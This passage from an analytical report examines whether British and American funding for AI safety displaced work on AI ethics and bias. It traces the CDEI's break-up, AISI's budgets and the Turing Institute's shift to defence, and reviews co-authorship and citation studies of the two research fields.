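Britain provides better evidence for displacement. Kyle kept the focus on loss of control and dropped bias, as critics of AI safety had predicted. But AISI had no substantial programme on bias to close, and the new team he announced was for crime. His successor, Liz Kendall, also justified the government's interest in AI by its importance to prosperity and national security. No published document shows that Kyle or anyone else cut research on discrimination to fund research on catastrophe.

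The focus on safety may still have contributed indirectly to the removal of bias from the institute's remit. In 2023 ministers assigned the study of bias to an institute they had founded mainly because of frontier models. Its staff, methods and contacts with companies suited that purpose, so bias was the easiest part of the remit to remove. A separate body might have defended the subject better, although the break-up of the former CDEI suggests that being separate from safety work gave little protection.

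The narrowing of the Great American AI Act in Congress between June and July 2026 looks more like crowding out. A committee has time for only a few AI bills, and this one went ahead without the provisions on workers. But those provisions already had opponents in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan may simply have started with the part most likely to pass, and they can still introduce the rest.

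## Did bodies working on social implications lose out?

In January 2025, fourteen months after it founded AISI, the British government broke up its specialist unit for responsible technology, which had started in 2018 as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). The unit was the closest thing the government had to an institute for the social implications of AI. University research on those subjects did better, because two large public programmes began and grew between 2022 and 2025. American researchers lost federal grants on bias and misinformation, but the administration that cancelled those grants had also turned against AI safety.

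### The history of the CDEI

The government announced the centre in its 2017 Budget. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) describes an advisory body that would enable "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation" and lay the foundations for adopting AI. Ministers provided £9 million to create it, according to the DMA, a trade association for marketers. In February 2019 the centre's chair, Roger Taylor, told a committee of MPs that it had £2.5 million for the next 12 months, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

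In 2020 the centre published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions, and in 2021 it published a plan for AI assurance. It also developed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. Someone who has lost a benefit could at least learn from such a record that software was involved in the decision.

Ministers changed the role and advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in September 2021 (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). From then on, the centre would concentrate on "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world" (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, *Continuing to improve equity diversity inclusion*, 2021). This shift towards helping organisations use data and AI came two years before AISI existed, so AISI can't have caused it.

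The new board's terms ended in September 2023, and ministers did not appoint another. In an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, explained that the terms had been fixed from the start and that the centre would instead use "a broader pool of expertise" from across its own department. But officials are a poor substitute for outsiders, who can criticise a policy without worrying about their careers. Marion Oswald, a departing member, wrote in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023) that government needed "critical friends" more than ever. Oswald called the change a "disbanding" and hoped the centre would keep its "distinct identity".

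The board closed five weeks before the Bletchley summit, and critics noticed the timing. *Government sacking independent AI advisors* (Horton, 2023) quotes Natalie Cramp, the head of a data company, who called the decision "deeply disappointing". But she blamed the lack of a coherent government strategy, and hoped the summit would lead ministers to take AI's threats and opportunities more seriously.

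On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also ran AISI, said in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) that the new name reflected the unit's role in helping organisations adopt AI responsibly, in support of economic growth. UKAuthority reported that DSIT stopped using the name "Office for AI" for another of its teams at the same time. The CDEI's renaming removed the word "ethics" and added "adoption", though ministers later said that the unit's remit had not changed.

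The unit lasted less than a year under that name. On 22 January 2025 it announced in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) that its teams were moving to three other parts of the department:

- Work on responsible AI in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and privacy technology went to the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees online public services.
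- AI assurance went to the new AI Opportunities Unit.
- Research on public attitudes went to a team working on digital inclusion.

The stated reason was to put specialists close to the people driving the adoption of AI. This could work well, because an ethicist who sits beside the team buying a benefits system can object before anyone signs the contract. But the ethicist now works for managers whose job is to get the system running, and no longer belongs to a unit that can publish its own critical reviews.

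### Its staff and money compared with AISI's

The CDEI was always small, and AISI passed it almost immediately.

| Date | CDEI, later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Frontier AI Taskforce, later AISI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | £2.5m for 12 months | Did not exist |
| End of March 2023 | 29.9 full-time-equivalent staff | Announced the following month |
| Later in 2023 | Advisory board ended | £100m initial budget, 14 researchers at first |
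| End of March 2024 | 32.9 full-time-equivalent staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May |
| 2025–26 | Broken up | £66m, more than 100 technical staff |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | None | £60m a year planned |

At a generous £100,000 a head, the unit's 33 people would have cost £3.3 million a year, a twentieth of what AISI received in 2025–26 (DSIT, 2025). The unit's staff figures come from ministers' answers in October 2025, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) and a Parallel Parliament page of the same name. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request disclosed that the Bletchley summit alone cost the department £27.7 million. That was eleven times what Taylor had for a year in 2019.

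Yet the CDEI's staff grew by a tenth in the year when ministers set up both the taskforce and AISI. In March 2024 it was recruiting for eight more posts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). The unit declined relative to AISI, but it had no net job losses in AISI's first year.

The work is much harder to trace after the break-up. On 20 October 2025 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the public-sector work had joined the Government Digital Service (Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025)). An MP had also asked how many people there did equivalent work, and Murray replied a day later that there was "no direct equivalence" and gave no number. He wrote that the unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate" and that other policy teams had absorbed its functions. Both answers can be true if the staff have mixed with other teams, but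 nobody outside government could tell from them whether 33 people still did this work or far fewer.

The government abolished the technology department in July 2026, which split up the work again. Verdict reports that the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department, which the CDEI had belonged to until 2023. Some of the CDEI's former work may therefore be back in that department, but without a unit of its own.

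AISI's position is strong, but its budget is not set to grow. Planned funding falls from £66 million to £60 million a year for the four years to 2030, and inflation will deepen the cut. DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations, while its overall research budget was due to grow faster than inflation. DSIT reported in its annual accounts that in November 2025 it also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, more than double AISI's £240 million over those four years.

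### What became of the Fairness Innovation Challenge

In his letter about bias on 24 February 2025, Kyle named two programmes, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance, both of which the former CDEI had led. Both still existed, so his statement to the committee was accurate, but the challenge had five weeks left to run.

Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge Applicant Briefing* (2023) shows that the previous government publicly set the programme's end date in October 2023, when applications opened. Each project could receive up to £130,000 and had to finish by 31 March 2025. Kyle therefore did not cut the programme short, but the scheme he gave as the reason AISI need not study bias was about to end.

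DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (December 2025) reports that four projects shared just over £465,000. One of them examined software that screens job applicants. Coefficient Systems had a language model write eight CVs for each of four jobs, identical except for the names. It then asked nine language models to rank the CVs, 200 times per job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction changed with the job. One model favoured women and Black candidates for a human resources post, but men and Asian candidates for a software engineering post. An audit that averaged the results over several jobs could therefore miss the bias, because opposite preferences would partly cancel out.

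King's College London studied a model that predicts which hospital patients are at risk of cardiac arrest. In tests on more than 10,000 patient records, the model did worse for people with short records, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. The hospital data also under-represented women, because doctors miss cardiac arrest more often in women than in men. The team redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90 per cent of test cases. At the Open University, the level of gender and disability bias in a system that alerts tutors to struggling students varied between course modules.

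The fourth project, by the Alan Turing Institute, found no significant difference in how a financial model treated text about richer and poorer parts of the world, but it found that a strongly positive sentence or some large numbers could change the model's output, which a fraudster might exploit. The department nonetheless concluded that all four projects had detected some bias.

These studies were small, but they tested systems in use or on trial in hospitals, universities and recruitment. The department called the results "a strong foundation for future work" but announced no second round. Lack of money is very unlikely to have been the reason, since repeating the whole challenge would cost about 0.7 per cent of AISI's annual budget.

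AI assurance has lasted longer. Its staff went to the AI Opportunities Unit, and assurance can include checks for discrimination. But companies mostly choose whether to have such checks, and Kyle described their purpose as adopting AI "safely and responsibly across the economy". He could have made a better argument about regulators, but he left it out of the letter. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office can enforce the law, unlike the CDEI. Both advised the challenge's projects, and both say they are continuing to work on AI. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024) reported that the government had promised £10 million in February 2024 to improve regulators' expertise in AI.

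### British research programmes that grew

In June 2023, while ministers were assembling the taskforce, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, gave £31 million for work on AI and society to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led from Southampton. Its head, the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn, said that AI "won't threaten humanity" but that its effects on people's wellbeing and rights needed study (University of Southampton (2023)). So the state was funding an open sceptic of extinction risk when its interest in that risk was at its height. Ramchurn later became a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

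UKRI added £4 million soon afterwards. The consortium, RAi UK, had put over £17 million into projects by the time it announced a round of international grants. According to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, its three largest projects deal with health and social care, law enforcement, and financial services. Oswald, who had regretted the end of the CDEI's board, works on the law enforcement project. Public money thus supported some of the expertise that ministers had let go in 2023, though professors with grants have less access to government departments than advisers do.

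A second programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), began in October 2022 to bring the arts, humanities and social sciences into AI research. Its directors are Ewa Luger and Shannon Vallor, the two professors who criticised the government's hiring of purely technical experts before Bletchley. BRAID received a further £7.6 million for a second phase, Museums and Heritage reported. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* gives its planned total as £15.9 million through 2028. By October 2026 it had awarded 25 fellowships and was due to end in May 2029, according to UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*. It also funded seven joint British and American projects on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI in 2025, when such work was losing support in Washington.

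Responsible AI UK has £35 million over four years, or £8.75 million a year, and BRAID has £15.9 million over about six years, or £2.65 million a year. Together they spend roughly £11 million a year, a sixth of AISI's budget but several times what the CDEI probably cost. Most of Britain's public money for work on AI's social implications had been going to universities all along, so counting only government units would give the false impression that Britain had abandoned the subject.

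Researchers appear to be adapting to the government's interest in security. In its annual report, RAi UK (2025) describes plans for a conference on AI in critical national infrastructure and a new strategy of "anticipating future threats" as well as improving present impact. Its council of international advisers recommended looking for "distinct, apolitical niches". This may just be good sense for anyone who wants to influence a government, and the consortium's projects still include equality law, health care and refugees' ability to recognise disinformation.

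The programme's four years end in about 2027. In its 2026 strategy, UKRI directs more than £1.6 billion to AI and makes "responsible and trustworthy AI" one of six priorities, including support for work on bias mitigation. But UKRI does not say how much each priority will get.

### The Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, moved resources away from social research. In April 2025 it planned to shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 projects and concentrate on defence, the environment and health, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. The previous December, scores of staff had signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in its leaders.

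In July, Kyle told the institute to focus on defence, security and "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that Britain controls itself. The institute accepted within weeks. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* quotes the institute's spokesperson as saying that as it closed or spun out projects, "we will reinvest in our new priority areas". Claridge's (2025) *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that the institute had cut or completed 78 projects by late October.

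This is the clearest British case of money moving from one kind of work to another. The institute had a more or less fixed income, including a £100 million public grant from 2024, and its own spokesperson described the transfer. But the money went to defence, and protecting a power station or helping the armed forces use AI is different from finding out whether advanced models deceive their developers. People worried about loss of control have also often been uneasy about military AI.

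The abandoned projects were not all about ethics. UnHerd (2025) mentions online safety and health inequality among the subjects that suffered. The article supports the cuts and complains that the institute was slow to see the importance of large language models and got lost in "highly politicized ethics debates". If officials shared that opinion, some social research lost its funding because they disliked it, and would have been vulnerable even if AISI had never existed. The institute also had problems unrelated to ethics. In 2026 an independent review for UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found good science but unsatisfactory value for money, and recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core".

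A peer in the House of Lords asked how ministers would stop the new defence programme from reducing funding for other AI research. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), described the shift towards security as a reform that would build on the institute's existing strengths.

### American grants, foundations and company teams

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced that it would end existing grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. It ended more than 1,000 grants within about two months. These came from every branch of science and education, so the total is not a good measure of the cuts to AI research. But studies of whether an algorithm disadvantages Black patients, or of how false stories spread,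 were now clearly at risk of losing funding.

Safety researchers did not gain from these cuts. The same administration had just removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST sought, and the foundation's stated reasons were political objections to the subjects. The American cuts are therefore the easiest to explain, and they give the least support to the view that concern about extinction displaced concern about bias.

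Private foundations moved in the opposite direction. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, together committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. In October 2025 a similar group launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, on subjects such as democracy, education and work. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in February 2025. None of these figures covers a whole field, and the foundations may have included money they would have spent anyway. Still, ethics funders evidently did not lose interest after the open letters of 2023.

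Ethics teams inside technology companies did shrink. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

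Lazar and Nelson had contrasted cuts of this kind with the companies' reported spending on safety. But companies cut safety teams too. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. A preference for safety would explain the loss of ethics teams but not of this one, and it fits Twitter's cuts poorly because Twitter had no safety programme of this kind to expand. Pressure to save money and release products would explain the loss of both ethics and safety teams.

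### What caused the losses

Safety crowds out ethics only if the two compete for limited resources and whoever divides those resources treats them as substitutes. This seemed possible at DSIT, where one secretary of state was responsible for both AISI and the CDEI. The staff figures are evidence against it for 2023 and early 2024, but they don't rule out that the CDEI would have grown faster if ministers had been less interested in frontier AI.

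The best evidence for displacement concerns outside advice. The fixed term of the CDEI's board ended in September 2023, but ministers could have appointed new members, as they had in 2021. That same month, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced its own advisory board. AISI inherited this arrangement, and the AI Security Institute describes its board as "national security and machine learning leaders" such as Yoshua Bengio. The department therefore gained outside experts on extreme risk within a few weeks of losing its outside experts on data ethics. Nobody has shown that ministers saw one board as a replacement for the other, but they clearly gave more attention to the Taskforce's.

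Reorganisation explains the form the break-up took in 2025, since every team had a named destination and the Government Digital Service was absorbing several other units at the time. If reorganisation were the whole explanation, roughly the same number of people should still be doing the same work. This can't be checked from Murray's answers, and the department's abolition will have made those people harder to count.

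A desire for economic growth explains more of the record than any alternative does. It fits the CDEI's new role in 2021, the word "adoption" in its 2024 name, the transfer of assurance to the AI Opportunities Unit, and the size of the Sovereign AI Unit. It also fits AISI's flat budget, which would be strange if fear of catastrophe were driving the department's spending. On this explanation, ministers of both parties valued ethics mainly as a way to get people to trust AI, and saw less need for a separate unit once they had decided to promote AI directly.

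The change of government in July 2024 probably affected the timing, because the expanded Government Digital Service was a Labour reform. It can't explain the end of the board or the new name, which both came under the Conservatives. Hostility to diversity programmes seems to have mattered much less in London than in Washington. A minister defended himself to Parliament by pointing to a fairness challenge, which he would not have done if he had wanted to please opponents of such programmes.

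Internal records could settle most of this. A Treasury submission proposing to use the CDEI's budget to pay for AISI would be strong evidence of crowding out, and so would a list of posts that moved from one to the other. Advice to ministers from autumn 2023 might show why they let the board lapse, and later records might show what happened to the eight vacancies of March 2024. If the records cover only duplication with the Government Digital Service, the case for crowding out will be weak.

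Responsible AI UK's funding runs out in about 2027, while the government has planned AISI's budget to 2030. UKRI will have to decide whether to renew the programme, replace it or spend the money on something else. That decision will be a test of whether bodies working on social implications lost out, and anyone will be able to check the result because UKRI publishes its grants.

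## Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, and their papers seldom discuss each other's work. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve computing conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to judge how about 3,500 papers treated the other field. Both studies found the two fields largely separate. Open conflict was rare, though. Fewer than 1 per cent of the papers in the second study rejected the other field's view of the problem.

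### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the conferences cover artificial intelligence or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched the papers for 114 keywords associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics, then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

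Each paper received a score:

safety score = safety keywords matched ÷ all keywords matched

A paper with a score of 1 was "pure safety", one with a score of 0 was "pure ethics", and anything in between was "mixed". Each author received a score in the same way, based on all their papers together. To map collaborations, Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection.

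They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of collaborations in which both people belong to the same field. This share was 83.1 per cent. Safety researchers did 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2 per cent of theirs with other ethics researchers.

Some collaborations would stay within a field even if nobody cared about fields. Of the 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed. If the pure authors had paired up at random among themselves, the share of same-field pairs would have been

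0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.51

If mixed authors count as a third group and everyone pairs up at random, the share falls to

0.270² + 0.220² + 0.510² ≈ 0.38

The measured separation should be compared with a chance baseline of 51 per cent, because the published percentages fit a count with only two groups. If 73.5 per cent of safety collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics collaborations stay within their own field, then for every collaboration between the fields there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics. Collaborations within a field therefore make up 4.91 out of 5.91, or 83.1 per cent. This is well above chance, though the gap is smaller than it would be against a baseline of 38 per cent or zero.

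### The authors who belong to both fields

The study describes two insular communities, but by its own labels 51 per cent of the regular authors have published on both subjects. This is partly because the labels depend on keywords, and anyone who writes more papers has more chances to match a keyword from the other list.

If authors with exactly two papers had written them at random from the whole collection, about 59 per cent of those authors would be mixed. If they had kept to one field and become mixed only by writing one of the mixed papers, which were 9.5 per cent of the total, the figure would be about 18 per cent. Both figures would be higher for authors with more papers. The real share suggests that researchers specialise, but that many of them cross over at some point.

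Under the strict labels, the 17 per cent of collaborations that cross the boundary also can't be between pure authors. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, it would go on both their records, and its keywords would make at least one of them a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller presumably placed each mixed author in the field where most of that person's keywords fell. This would hardly change the chance baseline, which is 52 per cent even with a 60–40 split between the fields.

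The figure of 83.1 per cent could be well above the true one, because the labels come from the same papers as the collaborations. Suppose an ethicist who is new to these conferences joins a safety researcher to write a paper that matches only safety keywords. That paper counts as evidence that the ethicist is a safety researcher, so their work may be recorded as a collaboration within safety. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors a thousand times. But shuffling removes both the similarity that comes from labelling co-authors by their shared papers and any real preference for one's own field, so it can't separate the two. Labels from another source, such as an author's department or doctoral training, would give a fairer test.

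Other errors probably have the opposite effect and make the fields look closer than they are. The safety keywords include "explainability", and the ethics keywords include "hate speech". A paper on how to explain a refused loan to the applicant might therefore count as safety, while one that tests whether a chatbot will produce racist abuse might count as mixed, even if its author has never read any AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints. This excludes few ethics papers from FAccT or AIES but much of the newest safety research from companies. The published figures don't show which errors are larger.

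### A few well-connected people

Two researchers who have never met may still be linked by a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, appeared in 88.1 per cent of those chains. (Their abstract says 5 per cent of papers, but they counted authors in the calculation.) They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7 per cent.

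But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the chains. The network does depend on a few people, but this has little to do with safety and ethics in particular, because people with many co-authors lie on most routes through a network.

The distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were connected within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the labels had been random. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety researchers, but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This suggests that ethics is a loosely connected field more than a closed one.

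### Four ways of treating the other field

People can learn from each other's work without writing a paper together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers said about the other field. They had 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and full texts for all but 19. They scored every paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how seriously it dealt with the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it joined the two fields' concerns. To get a 4 for integration, a paper had to build a shared definition, method or policy proposal that served both fields. They treated a score of 3 or 4 as high, which gives four possible combinations of high and low scores.

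| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A disengaged paper might propose a new way to measure fairness and never discuss safety, or mention it once in the introduction. A coexistence paper might test a model both for bias and for giving help with weapons, without considering ethicists' arguments about bias. A bridging paper might take a training method from safety research and examine whose values the model should learn through it. A confrontational paper might argue that people who fear losing control of AI systems assume the systems work much better than they do.

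Disengagement accounted for 95.4 per cent of all papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers were about twice as likely to fall into coexistence or bridging. These differences are statistically significant but rest on small numbers. Confrontation covered 26 ethics papers and six safety papers, and bridging covered 21 ethics papers and 38 safety papers. Reclassifying a few papers would not remove the gap in confrontation, but it might remove the one in bridging.

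### How far to trust the language model's scores

GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, gave the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose a four-point scale so that the model could not default to a middle score in uncertain cases. They then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from those it had classified as disengaged.

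They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people marking at random would sometimes agree:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. If chance would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.48 means the scorers agreed on 74 per cent of papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, and reduced the number of papers in the rare modes from 172 to 163.

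The later figures are higher partly because the researchers had seen the model's arguments. A well-written justification can persuade a reader who would have reached a different view alone, so the first pair of figures better reflects how hard the papers are to classify. Integration seems particularly hard to judge.

The main finding is more reliable than the agreement scores may suggest. The model's most likely serious mistake would be labelling many engaged papers as disengaged, and the researchers checked only 100 of the thousands it gave that label. Even if they had found no mistakes in those 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, or about 100 missed papers. Adding these to the 163 papers in the three rare modes would raise their share from 4.6 to about 7.5 per cent, and more than nine papers in ten would still be disengaged.

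Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, because they found it unclear how it differed in practice from other safety research. They acknowledge that it is a natural place to look for links between safety and ethics. The study therefore measures contact between the two established fields and probably undercounts researchers who have tried to combine the two.

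### Mentioning the other field and arguing with it

About 40 per cent of safety papers referred to ethics in some way, while 25 per cent of ethics papers referred to safety. Most of these references were superficial. Machine-learning conferences often ask authors to comment on the social impact of their work, and a sentence about fairness written to meet that request would count as a reference.

Of the ethics papers that mentioned safety, 5.5 per cent were confrontational, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mentioned ethics. The difference fits the distraction argument, but almost as many of those ethics papers were bridging (4.8 per cent) as confrontational.

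Researchers who engaged with the other field wrote about values more often than those who did not. Roughly 30 per cent of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, such as how to find out what people value, compared with about 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of these 91 papers dealt with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Researchers seem to find it easier to debate another field's principles than to take up its technical work. Papers in all three rare modes were also somewhat more likely than disengaged ones to discuss discrimination as a risk and less likely to contribute a method for reducing it, but these differences are too small to be sure of.

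The arguments were also milder than those in the open letters of 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another OpenAI model to go through the 163 papers in the rare modes and record each paper's stance on the main risks and remedies it discussed. Of 1,254 recorded stances, 71 per cent were endorsements and 26 per cent were endorsements with conditions. Only 17 were outright objections. No person independently checked the model's classifications, and it might have classified polite criticism as conditional support. But the academic literature evidently contains very little of the hostility that Aaronson noticed. Researchers may instead express it on social media and web forums, which the study did not cover.

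Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to compare the wording of safety and ethics papers year by year. They found that the two had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics papers. Safety researchers may have taken up subjects from ethics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that the similarity may also come from both groups now writing with the help of the same chatbots.

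### How safety researchers built a community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the safety side of the divide formed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they call safety researchers and their supporters an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They introduce the idea with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, discovers web forums about the future of AI, and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. The student later works at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

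The student in this story need not dislike AI ethics, or even have heard of it. A student who happened to join a reading group on algorithmic bias instead might have had an equally absorbing career in AI ethics. If many researchers choose their field this way, the two communities could stay apart for decades without any quarrel.

Money helped the safety community to grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded a large grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, which supported many organisations, researchers and media projects close to effective altruism. It closed within a year, when his exchange went bankrupt. Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed about the study in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed recalled wondering at the time whether the community would be gone by 2023, but it was "bigger than ever" in 2024. To survive the loss of such a donor, it must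 have had other sources of support, including the forums and career advice that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

The interview also suggests that it wasn't always clear who belonged to the community. Some of the fund's grants went to computer science professors, who used them to take a term off teaching and, according to Ahmed, thought of them as ordinary research money. Ahmed also met people in effective altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Whatever these people believed, a grant list or a co-authorship map would show them as members of the safety movement.

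Ahmed's most serious charge is about disclosure. Ahmed's colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to effective altruism. Ahmed argued that with more openness, people would begin to see "how some of these voices are crowding out others". Hidden funding is a good reason to be suspicious of advice, but it is not evidence that anyone else lost a place. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, was more specific, saying that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asking how much "oxygen" this used up. Congressional offices have limited time, so this is a likely place for crowding out, but Metcalf did not name a proposal or an adviser that the fellows had displaced.

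Metcalf also told Hendrix that most work on AI was already practical and aimed at improving people's lives. Metcalf thought this work lacked the safety movement's money, attention and coherence, and was "not speaking with one voice". This fits Roytburg and Miller's data, in which ethics researchers form a loose network. If Metcalf is right, ethics lacks organisation as well as money, and cutting safety funding would not make it better organised.

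Ethics researchers also have habits that an outsider might call insular. Jenna Burrell, the other editor, assembled the issue from papers about power that had struggled to find a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. This is a reasonable way to get neglected research published, but safety researchers could defend their own forums on similar grounds. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone else has. Without a comparable study of ethics researchers, we can't tell whether the safety community is more closed.

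Safety may also be less unified than the phrase "epistemic community" suggests. *What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science doctoral students, mapped the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that the leading companies were surprisingly insular and that universities were more central. A small number of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between academia and industry, held the network together. Readers objected that 200 hand-picked papers were a narrow base. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, similarly calls safety a "space between fields", linked by researchers with mixed credentials.

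These findings are compatible with Ahmed's, because people can read the same forums and share the same fears without writing papers together. Ideas can likewise pass between safety and ethics even if researchers in the two fields never co-author a paper.

### Whether one literature grew at the other's expense

If safety had crowded out ethics among researchers, the number of ethics papers should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. At the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, the two fields' combined output rose almost fourfold in four years, from 510 papers in 2020 to 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023 and 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 1,275 leaves out two of the largest conferences, whose proceedings were not yet available.

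These yearly totals combine the two fields, but the totals for the whole period indicate that the conference literature on ethics grew while safety became prominent. There were 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers. If half of the papers in 2020, or 255, were about ethics, then ethics researchers published an average of 541 a year over the next five years, more than twice as many. Their output could have stayed flat or fallen only if nearly every paper in 2020 was about ethics.

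This doesn't rule out a smaller loss. The number of ethics papers could have risen quickly until 2022 and then levelled off as growth shifted to safety papers. Both literatures might also have grown because language models attracted researchers from many backgrounds. Counting conference papers also misses ethics research published in law reviews, books or campaigners' reports.

There is some evidence that researchers at AI companies have increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and have given less attention to problems that arise once people are using a model, such as bias. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, found this shift in 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and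 OpenAI with that of six American universities.

Safety work is more likely to crowd out ethics work at companies than at conferences, because one employer decides how a limited number of researchers spend their time. Strauss and colleagues say that commercial pressures and concern about existential risk took precedence. A count of papers can show that the subjects changed, but not which of these caused the change. Alignment research also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so a company that cared only about profit might have chosen it too. Companies cut both ethics and safety teams between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that commercial pressure was at least part of the reason.

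### Whether the separation does harm

Roytburg and Miller believe that two disagreements lie behind the divide. One is the distraction argument, and the other, which they call the scoping argument, is the complaint that ethics researchers ask for things like "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change in a model. Their study did not test whether these disagreements keep researchers from collaborating.

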